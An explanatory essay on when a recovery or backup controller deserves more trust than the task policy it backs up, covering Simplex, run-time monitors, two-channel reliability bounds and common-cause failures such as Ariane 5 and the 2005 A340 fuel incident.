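# Whether a recovery policy can be trusted more than the policy it backs up

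## What is a recovery policy, and what would it mean to trust it more?

A recovery policy is a controller that takes over a machine when the usual controller is about to let it fail. Engineers build such pairs into aircraft, spacecraft, cars and walking robots, usually because the usual controller is a neural network, a complicated planner or a human, and nobody can verify it to the standard the application requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case from May 2016. An F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system that had entered service less than two years earlier rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

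The "roll level and pull up" manoeuvre cannot navigate, refuel or land, and as a general way of flying it is far worse than the student. It was still the right thing to have in control for those few seconds. Anyone who claims that a recovery policy deserves more trust than the policy it backs up therefore has to specify in which situations, and by what measure.

### States, policies and a cart

A system's state is a list of quantities sufficient to predict what the system will do next under a given action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The task policy pursues the goal but may not be safe. The recovery policy's only job is to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. A monitor determines when to switch control between them.

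Names vary between fields. Control engineers also call the task policy the primary, nominal or advanced controller, and the recovery policy the backup, fallback or safety controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as they can, from "reversionary" controllers, which finish the task in a simpler way once the main controller has misbehaved.

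A cart rolling towards a wall can illustrate the remaining terms. Its state is its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. It moves at 10 m/s, and its recovery policy only brakes, at b = 5 m/s². Stopping takes v/b = 2 seconds at an average speed of 5 m/s, so the cart needs 10 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2b), so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At 20 m/s, the cart would need 40 m.

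The failure set, F, contains every state the system must never enter. For the cart, these are the states with d ≤ 0. A state outside F can still be unsafe. A cart 6 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the same warning in *The Safety Filter* about a drone that has not collided with an obstacle but is flying toward it too fast to avoid it.

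A set of states, S, is invariant under a policy if the system, once in S, stays there as long as the policy is in control. Under the braking policy, the states with v = 0 and d > 0 form an invariant set, since a parked cart stays parked. A controller cannot check every step of an endless future, but it can check once whether the system has reached an invariant set that lies wholly outside F. If it has, the system will stay outside F as long as the policy is in control.

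A recoverable state is one from which the recovery policy reaches such a set without passing through failure. In notation, the recoverable set is

R = {x : under the recovery policy, the path from x avoids F and reaches S}.

For the cart, R contains the states with d > v²/(2b). *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds a time limit to this definition, requiring the path to stay clear of failure for a fixed period and lie in S at the end of it. Under either definition, R depends on the recovery policy. A cart 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s is in a recoverable state if its policy brakes at 5 m/s², but not if it brakes at 4 m/s², because it would then need 12.5 m to stop.

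### One control cycle

Suppose the controller runs ten times a second, so the cart covers 1 m per cycle at full speed. At 11.5 m from the wall, the task policy proposes to hold the cart's speed. The monitor predicts that after one cycle the cart will be at 10.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s, and that the recovery policy could then stop it with half a metre to spare, so the proposal goes through to the motors.

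One cycle later the task policy proposes the same action. This time the predicted state, 9.5 m at 10 m/s, is not recoverable. The monitor rejects the action, the recovery policy brakes from 10.5 m, and the cart stops half a metre short of the wall.

The monitor checks only whether the recovery policy will still work after the proposed action, so it doesn't need to assess whether the task policy is competent. If the check fails, the recovery policy still works from the present state, as the previous cycle's check established. The cart therefore stays safe from one cycle to the next, provided that it started in a recoverable state and the predictions are right. Hsu and colleagues call this scheme model predictive shielding.

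Designs differ in when they return control after a takeover. A "latched" system leaves the recovery policy in control until some release condition holds; the F-16 system keeps flying its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the check passes again. If the cart's task policy keeps outputting "hold speed", an unlatched monitor gives it control back at 4.5 m/s, about 2.5 m from the wall, and takes control away again one cycle later. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators.

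The Simplex architecture uses a hard switch between the two policies, but some other designs do not. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to play a simulated touchdown game, the filter first searches for a safe action close to the one the task policy proposed, and uses a learned fallback policy only if it finds none. *SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on physical robots, replaces a proposed action when a learned estimate of its risk, or the uncertainty of that estimate, passes a threshold. In both systems the recovery policy is also learned, so the grounds for trusting it are less obvious than they are for a brake.

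### Three claims in one phrase

Hobbs and colleagues define assurance as "justified confidence" that a system functions as intended. Calling one policy "more trusted" than another can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different justification.

- The average claim: put in charge from ordinary starting states, the recovery policy would fail less often than the task policy.
- The takeover claim: from the states where the monitor hands over control, the recovery policy fails less often than the task policy would have if it had carried on.
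- The system claim: the task policy, monitor and recovery policy together fail less often than the task policy alone.

The average claim does not imply the other two, as the cart shows. Suppose its recovery policy instead brakes at 2 m/s², and so needs 25 m to stop, while the monitor stays the same. The cart approaches the wall 10,000 times from 50 m away. The task policy brakes in time on 9,990 approaches and fails to brake on ten. The recovery policy would stop the cart every time with 25 m to spare if it were in control from the start, so the average claim is true. But the monitor switches to it only on the ten bad approaches, 10.5 m from the wall, and each time the cart hits the wall at about 7.6 m/s. The combined system has exactly as many collisions as the task policy alone, though at lower speed.

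Moving the takeover point back beyond 25 m could fix this, but the recovery policy would then interrupt nearly every approach, including the 9,990 that the task policy would have handled by itself. Whether a recovery policy can be trusted therefore depends on both the policy and the states in which a particular monitor activates it.

### Why takeover states are a selected sample

A monitor takes control from the task policy in response to danger, and the less it interferes, the harder the states it leaves to the recovery policy. Hsu and colleagues point out that the least restrictive filter needs to intervene only near the boundary of the safe set. Designers have reasons to delay the takeover until the system is close to that boundary. Engineers developing the F-16 system measured how late pilots themselves would begin a recovery, and settled on a criterion under which an activation counts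 as nuisance-free only if it comes within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Whatever brought the system to the boundary may also still be affecting it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this point about human operators who take over from automatic control. When they have to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so unusual actions are necessary and the operator "needs to be more rather than less skilled" than average. The same argument applies when a recovery policy takes over.

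*RoboRecover* (2026) measured the gap in success rates between ordinary and takeover states for six vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Every model succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from the normal starting positions. When the test began partway through a task, from states that earlier deviations had produced, the best of the six succeeded 64.40% of the time.

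A fall that hit all policies equally would leave their ranking intact, and the average claim would still be a fair guide. But *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking can reverse. In the experiment, one policy ran until it failed, a human operator took over from those failures, and a copy of the policy was trained on the operator's successful recoveries. From normal starts, the original completed 43.9% of its tasks and the recovery-trained copy only 14.0%. From the original's own failure states, at the three easier of five difficulty levels, the original completed 22.2% and the copy 51.9%. Anyone choosing a recovery policy by its average score would have picked the original, which did worse from those failure states. The experiment measured task completion in simulation, not accidents, and part of the copy's deficit came from slower movements that ran out the clock.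 The original's low score from failure states is also partly due to the experimenters choosing states where it had already gone wrong. That selection suits the question here, because a monitor selects takeover states in much the same way.

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error, in which a policy looks safe when run from the initial state but is unsafe at takeover. Policies trained to withhold a prohibited task, such as switching on a stove, took over from an unrestricted policy that was already carrying it out. Some policies that left the stove alone from the initial state switched it on in nearly all episodes after an early takeover, and in all episodes after a takeover midway. Takeover could also lead to more physical incidents, such as dropped objects. These occurred in 12.1% of episodes when the unrestricted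 policy carried on, but in 14.4% to 27.5% after takeover by policies trained with five of the six existing methods compared. Tests from ordinary starts would have missed these failures, because a policy that declines to begin a task never reaches the middle of it.

### From the takeover to the whole system

The takeover claim comes close to the system claim, and in one case the two coincide. Let q be the share of runs in which a takeover happens, t the chance that the task policy would have gone on to fail from those takeover states, and r the chance that the recovery policy fails from them. Up to the takeover, the combined system and the task policy alone behave identically. If the recovery policy then keeps control to the end of the run, the combined system's failure rate is lower by

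q × (t − r).

With takeovers in 1% of runs, t = 30% and r = 10%, the pair prevents two failures per thousand runs. The value of t also depends on the monitor. A monitor that triggers too easily includes many states that the task policy would have survived, which lowers t. The recovery policy must then be even more reliable to reduce failures overall, since a needless takeover can itself cause harm.

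Once control returns to the task policy, one of the two claims can be true without the other. The task policy must continue from wherever the recovery policy left the system, which may be a state it has seldom met. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) treats this as a shift in the distribution of states. Interventions change the actions, which change the later states, and a task policy trained on undisturbed demonstrations has to handle those states. The effect is greater when the task policy learns with a recovery policy in place, because the takeovers change the experience it learns from. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a study of simulated walking robots, found that sufficiently poor recovery controllers led to roughly three times as many falls during training as a standard learning algorithm with no recovery policy, and also ruined task learning. Testing the system claim directly requires comparing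 whole runs with and without the recovery policy.

### What kinds of evidence could support each claim

A proof can cover every state in a set, including states nobody has tried. For the cart, it shows that braking succeeds from every state where the distance to the wall is greater than v²/(2b). This directly supports the takeover claim, provided that the monitor always hands over inside the set. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and that the sensors report d and v correctly. Hsu and colleagues distinguish robust guarantees, which hold for every disturbance within a stated bound, from probabilistic ones, which allow a small stated probability of failure even when all the assumptions are true.

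Testers can collect failure statistics without a model of the system, but the statistics describe only the kind of states that the tests sampled. Trials from ordinary starting states provide evidence about the average claim. The useful quantity for the takeover claim is the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the recovery policy is needed to prevent a failure. To estimate it, testers have to start the recovery policy from states like those in which real demands arise, and a good system produces few examples of such states.

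A run-time check tests whether the recovery policy would work in the current situation. The monitor simulates the policy from the state that the proposed action would lead to, as in the cart's control cycle, and accepts the action only if the simulated path ends in safety. Kim and colleagues stress that this check certifies only the simulated trajectory and does not require the recovery policy to succeed from every state. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of design. One extensively verifies the recovery policy, the monitor and the switching logic before deployment. The other assumes nothing about the recovery policy in advance and predicts its path while the system runs, so safety depends heavily on the accuracy of the prediction.

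## Why would a simpler recovery policy deserve more trust?

The oldest reason for trusting a recovery policy more than a task policy is that it is simpler. A controller that only brakes gives its designers fewer chances to make a mistake than one that plans a route through traffic, and it takes less work to check. But a claim about trust needs a failure rate, and inferring a lower failure rate from this reduced effort takes several assumptions, some of which fit a nuclear reactor better than a robot.

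### A finite budget for finding mistakes

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known version of the argument in 2001, in an article titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slide summary, which has the same title, lists three postulates. The first is that complexity causes bugs. The second is that developers find the first bugs quickly and the last ones slowly, if ever. The third is that every budget is finite, so effort spent on a second version of a program is taken from the first.

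Complexity here means logical complexity, which depends on how many cases someone has to check to establish that a program is correct. A formula that satisfies the postulates is

R = e^(−kLt/E),

where R is the chance that the program runs for a time t without failing, L is its logical complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. The failure rate is kL/E, so making a program ten times simpler does as much good as multiplying its budget by ten.

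*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, applies the formula to a program that runs for ten years on average before it fails. Suppose a team splits a fixed budget evenly among however many versions it writes, and the versions fail independently. The formula then gives these results.

| How the team spends its budget | Systems that fail in the first year, per 1,000 |
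|---|---|
| One version | 95 |
| Three versions that vote | 167 |
| Two equally complex versions, with a perfect check that picks a working one | 33 |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, with the same perfect check | 4 |

Voting does worse than a single version because each of the three programs gets only a third of the effort. The simple backup does best, but a good part of its lead comes from the perfect check, which lowers the figure from 95 to 33 even without simplification. According to Foo, Sha conceded that independent failures and a perfect check are both hard to achieve in practice. The ranking of the designs therefore deserves more weight than the numbers.

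A backup can be a tenth as complex only if it does less. The course slides give power steering as an example. The driver must still be able to control the car if the power fails, so a mechanical linkage still turns the wheels. The linkage doesn't make steering easy, because that is a matter of performance, not safety.

### What counts as simple

Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777's flight controls as a working example. The normal controller, sophisticated software written for that aircraft, optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope, the states in which the secondary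 controller could keep the aircraft stable.

Sha calls the control software for a large airliner simple, though it is more complex than a brake, because it has low residual complexity, meaning that little checking remains to be done. Even a long program has no residual complexity once it has been formally verified. This definition lets in many more recovery policies, but it also changes the reason for trusting them. The 747 control laws are supported by a track record, which is evidence for the average claim because most of it must come from ordinary flights. The envelope rule makes that record relevant to takeovers. If the normal controller never leaves the states that the older control laws can handle, the secondary controller should not take over an aircraft it cannot fly.

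### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design for combining the two kinds of software is called Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi had already presented it in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (1996) as a way to upgrade running systems. At the time, engineers were starting to install commercial components that they could not be sure were free of bugs.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. A team has verified a slow method, bubble sort, and has a fast program that it cannot verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

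Control is harder than sorting in two ways. A monitor often cannot tell whether a command is correct, and a bad command moves the machine before the recovery policy takes over, whereas bubble sort starts from the original list. Like the cart's monitor, Simplex handles both problems by rejecting a command only if it might lead to a state that the recovery policy cannot stabilise.

As Foo summarises it, Sha wants the recovery side to use well-understood classical controllers, a bare operating system and proven hardware. The task side can use commercial software and methods that are difficult to verify, such as neural networks. Designers then work out the recoverable set, which Sha calls the recovery region. They can calculate it for many machines, but for some chemical processes nobody has a precise enough model, so they may have to map it by experiment. Sha's group built a public demonstration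 with a real inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Visitors could upload their own deliberately buggy controllers over the web and watch the system take back control before the rod fell.

A simple recovery policy protects the system only if it can run. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the recovery policy or the switching software, and that the recovery policy always runs on time. Even a flawless braking routine may fail both conditions if it shares an overloaded processor with the task policy.

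### From simplicity to a failure probability

Simplex is a way of building a system, and it doesn't establish how reliable the result is. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied the reliability of systems with one complex and one simple channel, where a channel is a complete path from sensing to action. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s.

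Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, much of it for functions beyond a simple shutdown, such as testing its own hardware. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most one in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. An engineer could plausibly argue that it has no design faults, though a regulator would be unlikely to accept that as certain.

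Two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³ do not, in general, make a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁶, because a demand that one channel fails on is probably harder than average for the other as well. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by describing the simple channel, B, by the probability pB that it is not perfect, where perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it operates. For the complex channel, A, they use an ordinary probability of failure on demand, pA.

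1. On a random demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The system cannot fail if A succeeds or if B is perfect, so the only combination that matters is A failing while B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still handle the demand. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for that and assume that it fails whenever A does. Hence P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
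3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. For a known pA, the existence of a flaw somewhere in B gives no information about whether A fails on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just pA, and P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Step 4 works only if the argument considers whether B is perfect, rather than whether B failed on this demand. A failure by B would suggest that the demand is difficult and raise the chance that A fails too. Imperfection is a property of B across all demands, so knowing that B is imperfect doesn't suggest that this particular demand is difficult.

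Suppose a hundred equally competent teams each build a channel B by the same process, and one of the hundred contains a flaw. If pA is 10⁻³, ninety-nine of the systems never fail, and the other fails on up to one demand in a thousand. The average failure rate is therefore at most one in 100,000, the product of pA and the one-in-a-hundred chance of a flaw. But any one plant has either a perfect backup or a flawed one that may not help at all, and the 10⁻⁵ figure reflects that nobody knows which.

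### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The bound assumes that somebody knows pA and pB. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, like the toss of a coin known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the world, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more evidence can reduce it. Steps 1 to 4 deal only with aleatory uncertainty.

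Assessors' beliefs about pA and pB may well be linked. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on B too. Suppose they think it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001, or badly, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.019. The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², whose product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two products is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, because pA and pB are both high in the same case.

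Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to collect all such shared worries in one term, C, the probability that a common fault defeats both channels. They assume the worst about it, namely that with such a fault A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. If PA and PB stand for the assessors' own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect, leaving shared faults aside, the bound becomes

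P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻². The product of PA and PB is 10⁻⁵, and adding C gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times better than channel A alone. Testers can support the value for PA by running the channel on randomly chosen realistic demands, which is feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. The value for C follows British nuclear practice, which recommends not claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

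Half of that total already comes from C. If better engineering brought both PA and PB down to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, then, simplifying the recovery policy hardly helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults it shares with the task policy.

### Where a probability of perfection could come from

PB is the least familiar of the three numbers. The evidence for estimating it can include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets the specification, and tests without a failure. A proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests shows that the software is imperfect, and the channel has to be replaced. Littlewood and Rushby cite a suggestion that values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible for PB, but admit that nobody has experience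 assessing such probabilities. They are somewhat encouraged by the service record of aircraft software, which is consistent with much of that software being free of critical faults.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that a long run of tests without failures may mean either that the channel is perfect or that it fails extremely rarely. If an assessor has only limited prior beliefs and always assumes the worst about the rest, even an infinite run of successes may not raise confidence in perfection.

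They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a probability of failure on demand below some small number ε. With pB now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB,

and setting ε to zero gives back the original result. Testing can support this weaker claim. In one illustration, the assessor starts with at least a 22% chance that the channel is perfect. Going from 100,000 failure-free tests to ten million leaves the upper bound on the chance of imperfection at 76%. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the same extra testing cuts the bound on the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect from 74% to about 0.014%.

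The bound depends heavily on the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor protection system that meets about two demands a year for fifty years. An ε of about 10⁻⁴ gives 99% confidence that the system will never fail in its lifetime. But with pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², that ε gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the product of pA and pB. ε has to be well below that product to keep the benefit of multiplying, and showing this by testing takes far more demands than any reactor will ever produce.

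An assessor's remaining doubt can also dominate the result. In another of their examples, ε is 10⁻⁷ and an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The worst-case expected failure probability is still about 0.05, because the remaining 5% of doubt allows for the possibility that the system always fails. If the assessor can also rule out any pA above 10⁻³ and any pB above 10⁻¹, the figure drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. One reviewer doubted that assessors facing legal consequences would commit to numbers like these. Zhao and colleagues replied that an assessor who can't commit to them should decline to make the claim.

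Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that when the bound is updated from experience, the assumptions behind it stay conservative while neither channel fails, but may not once failures occur. Failures of channel A alone can even lead to the prediction that the system is certainly perfect. This follows from step 2 of the derivation. If an imperfect B always fails when A does, then seeing B cope with one failure of A proves that B is perfect. An operator who applied this reasoning to a recovery policy would conclude that it was perfect after its first successful rescue.

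### Neural networks and cluttered surroundings

A recovery policy that is known to fail sometimes does not lower the product bound. Its probability of imperfection is 1, so the bound is pA × 1, the failure probability of the task policy alone. Most learned recovery policies are known to fail sometimes, and even the best model in *RoboRecover* often failed from takeover states. Such a policy may still prevent many failures, but the evidence for trusting it has to come from its measured performance at takeover.

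A neural network could in principle count as simple in Sha's sense if someone verified its behaviour over every state in which it might take control. Its residual complexity would then be zero for the verified property, and trust in it would rest on the proof. Engineers currently keep large networks mostly out of this role. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) builds on Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, and has those models perform the task. The safe controller is less capable so that engineers can analyse it, and might brake, hover or limit speed.

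These actions are simple, but whether they are safe depends on the surroundings. A cart on an empty track can safely stop, but a car in fast traffic may have to choose between braking, swerving and pulling over. To choose, its recovery policy needs to know where the other vehicles are and where they are going. Its perception system then has to be perfect too, because Littlewood and Rushby apply "perfect" to a channel's whole design, not only to its code. They also argue, in discussing monitors, that a rule for inferring events from sensor data works better at some times than at others, so engineers should describe it by its reliability and not call it perfect. The same must be true of a recovery policy that has to recognise free space. Its chance of failure varies with the difficulty of the scene, so step 4 no longer applies.

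*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where computer-controlled cars sometimes collided. A Simplex redesign of the vision system raised the share of correct position reports to at least 99%, and the cars now stop when their positions are uncertain. Up to 1% of reports may still be wrong, but the design is sensible because a stopped car in that laboratory is usually safe.

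Designers can regain some of the lost simplicity by restricting the task policy, as Boeing did with the 777. If a delivery robot always moves slowly enough to stop within the space it can see to be clear, braking remains an adequate recovery policy in many more situations. This makes the robot slower, and something could still run into it after it stops.

### The monitor also has to work

At Sizewell B, each channel detects the danger and shuts down the reactor by itself. A recovery policy does nothing until a monitor hands it control, so a flaw in either can defeat the rescue. Let pM be the probability that the monitor is imperfect and pR the probability that the recovery policy is. The chance that at least one of them is flawed is at most pM + pR, and the same derivation gives

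P(system fails) ≤ pA × (pM + pR),

before adding C. With both at 10⁻² and pA at 10⁻³, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice what it would be if only the recovery policy could be flawed.

Even this holds only if the monitor and the recovery policy fit together, so that every handover falls inside the recovery policy's recoverable set. The weakly braked cart in the previous section hit the wall because its monitor was set for stronger brakes, even though the monitor and the brakes each worked as designed.

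Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a complex channel checked by a simple monitor. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the complex channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for failures in shared parts such as sensors. If a task policy fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 10⁻³ probability of being imperfect, there would be at most one undetected failure per million hours from causes they don't share. Aviation guidelines similarly suggest that a system can reach the highest assurance level, A, with a main channel built only to level C if its monitor is built to level A. But the monitor in Littlewood and Rushby's analysis only raises an alarm. Another system has to respond, and they left that recovery mechanism to future work.

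A backup alarm doesn't help if other software suppresses it. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that moved fuel between tanks gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate, simpler unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer was programmed to ignore this warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended changing the logic so that the simpler unit could always trigger the warning.

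## Will the recovery policy fail at the same moments as the task policy?

If two policies each fail in one dangerous situation in a thousand, they will fail together in one in a million only if their failures are independent. Designers can't assume that, because situations that are hard for one policy are often hard for the other, and the two may share a sensor, a perception network or a mistaken requirement. The product bound in the previous section avoids this problem only for a backup that has some chance of being flawless. A learned recovery policy usually has flaws, so its value depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the task policy.

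### Easy and hard demands

In a two-channel system, a demand is any occasion when at least one channel must act, such as when an obstacle appears in front of a robot. Any one program either fails on a demand x or doesn't, so the difficulty of x for a channel, θ(x), is the share of programs that would fail on x among all those the channel's development process might have produced. For a learned policy, we can imagine repeating the training many times with different random seeds. Channel A's probability of failure on demand, pfdA, is the average of θA over all the demands that occur in operation.

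If the two channels fail independently on any given demand, the chance that both fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so over all demands

P(both fail) = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB).

Littlewood and Rushby take this formula from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller. The covariance is positive when demands that are harder than average for one channel also tend to be harder than average for the other.

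Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's demands occur in low sun. The task policy fails on a tenth of these and on no others, so its overall failure probability is 10⁻³. The recovery policy has the same overall failure probability, but it could fail on different demands.

| Where the recovery policy fails | Covariance | Demands on which both fail, per million |
|---|---|---|
| On a tenth of the low-sun demands | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
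| On one in a thousand demands of every kind | 0 | 1 |
| On a tenth of the night-time demands, which make up another 1% | −10⁻⁶ | 0 |

Testing the recovery policy on ordinary demands would give the same failure rate in all three cases. But in the first case, the recovery policy fails on one in ten of the demands that the task policy fails on. If both policies failed on the same thousandth of demands, the recovery policy would never help.

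The formula assumes that the two policies fail independently once the demand is fixed. A demand therefore has to include the state of anything the policies share, such as whether the camera lens is dirty.

Engineers can rarely show by testing that the two policies fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires. Even showing with 95% confidence that the policies fail together at most once in a million demands takes about three million demands without a joint failure. Anyone who could run that many tests would have measured the joint failure rate directly and wouldn't need to assume independence.

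### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and tested their own work. Each version then had to pass 200 acceptance tests, with different inputs for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson ran the programs that passed on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

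The programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The worst failed on 0.9%, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The difference was significant at the 99% confidence level.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives later figures that can be used to estimate the size of the effect. If failures were independent, a vote among three of these programs should go wrong on at most about 1.5 inputs per million. The actual average was about 40 per million, some 27 times that rate but still about 17 times better than a single program. In a similar NASA experiment with 20 programs, voting cut the failure rate thirtyfold, from 0.006 to 0.0002, which was only about twice the rate expected with independent failures. Diversity helped a great deal in both experiments, but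 nobody could have worked out the size of the benefit in advance.

Two programs could fail together because of different bugs. Many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs, so comparing the code of two policies for a common mistake is a weak check. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest this is because people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

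Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading proponent of the voting method, objected that the students had worked too casually, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, the programs had failed more often than theirs, and that nobody at UCLA had tested for independence. The NASA programs came from a process close to the one Avizienis recommended, and their failures were not independent either.

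Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. Their 27 programs all did the same job, so an input that was hard for one was likely to be hard for the rest. A recovery policy that only brakes does a different job from a task policy that plans a route, so different demands may be hard for it. Designers therefore have reason to hope for a small covariance, but they still need evidence for it in each system.

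### Backups that stopped for the same reason

Identical copies are the extreme case, because they fail on the same demands. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Both units had the same hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket through these steps.

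1. Software for aligning the units before launch kept running after lift-off, when it no longer served any purpose. It did so because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the software was converting it.
3. The standby unit treated the error as a fault and shut down its processor, as its specification required. The active unit did the same within the next 72-millisecond cycle.
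4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Board criticised the programme for planning only for such faults, and noted that the rocket had switched off two physically sound units. Separately written software for the standby unit might have helped, but not reliably, because the specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory and a second team would have been missing the same information.

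The Airbus A340 in the fuel emergency described in the previous section had more varied backups. Besides the separate unit whose low-fuel warning never reached the crew, it had two fuel computers, each with a checking processor that calculated fuel quantities by a different method. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), found that automatic fuel transfer had stopped about three hours after take-off, some eight hours before the first engine ran down.

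The fuel computer in charge had probably lost its connection to the warning system as well as to the pumps. Each of the backups failed to help because some part of the system still counted that computer as working:

- The second fuel computer was supposed to take over if it was the healthier of the two, but it may have been in a worse state.
- The checking processor should have shut down the faulty computer when no warning went out, but software errors prevented this.
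- The warning computer ignored the separate unit's signal because at least one fuel computer appeared to be working.

At the rate the tank was emptying, the separate unit's signal would have given the crew about twenty minutes before the tank ran dry. Littlewood and Rushby call the incident essentially a common-cause failure and trace it to a flawed idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health, which had entered the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. Designers of a recovery system would repeat the mistake if their monitor relied on the task policy's status report to decide whether recovery was needed.

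### What two learned policies may share

Suppose the same company trains the delivery robot's task and recovery policies separately, both as neural networks. The two policies could still have a lot in common.

Both policies can fail at once if they rely on the same sensor. For example, dirt on the only camera hides a kerb from both. The software that cleans up sensor readings can also be a common point of failure. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The algorithm had no backup of a different design.

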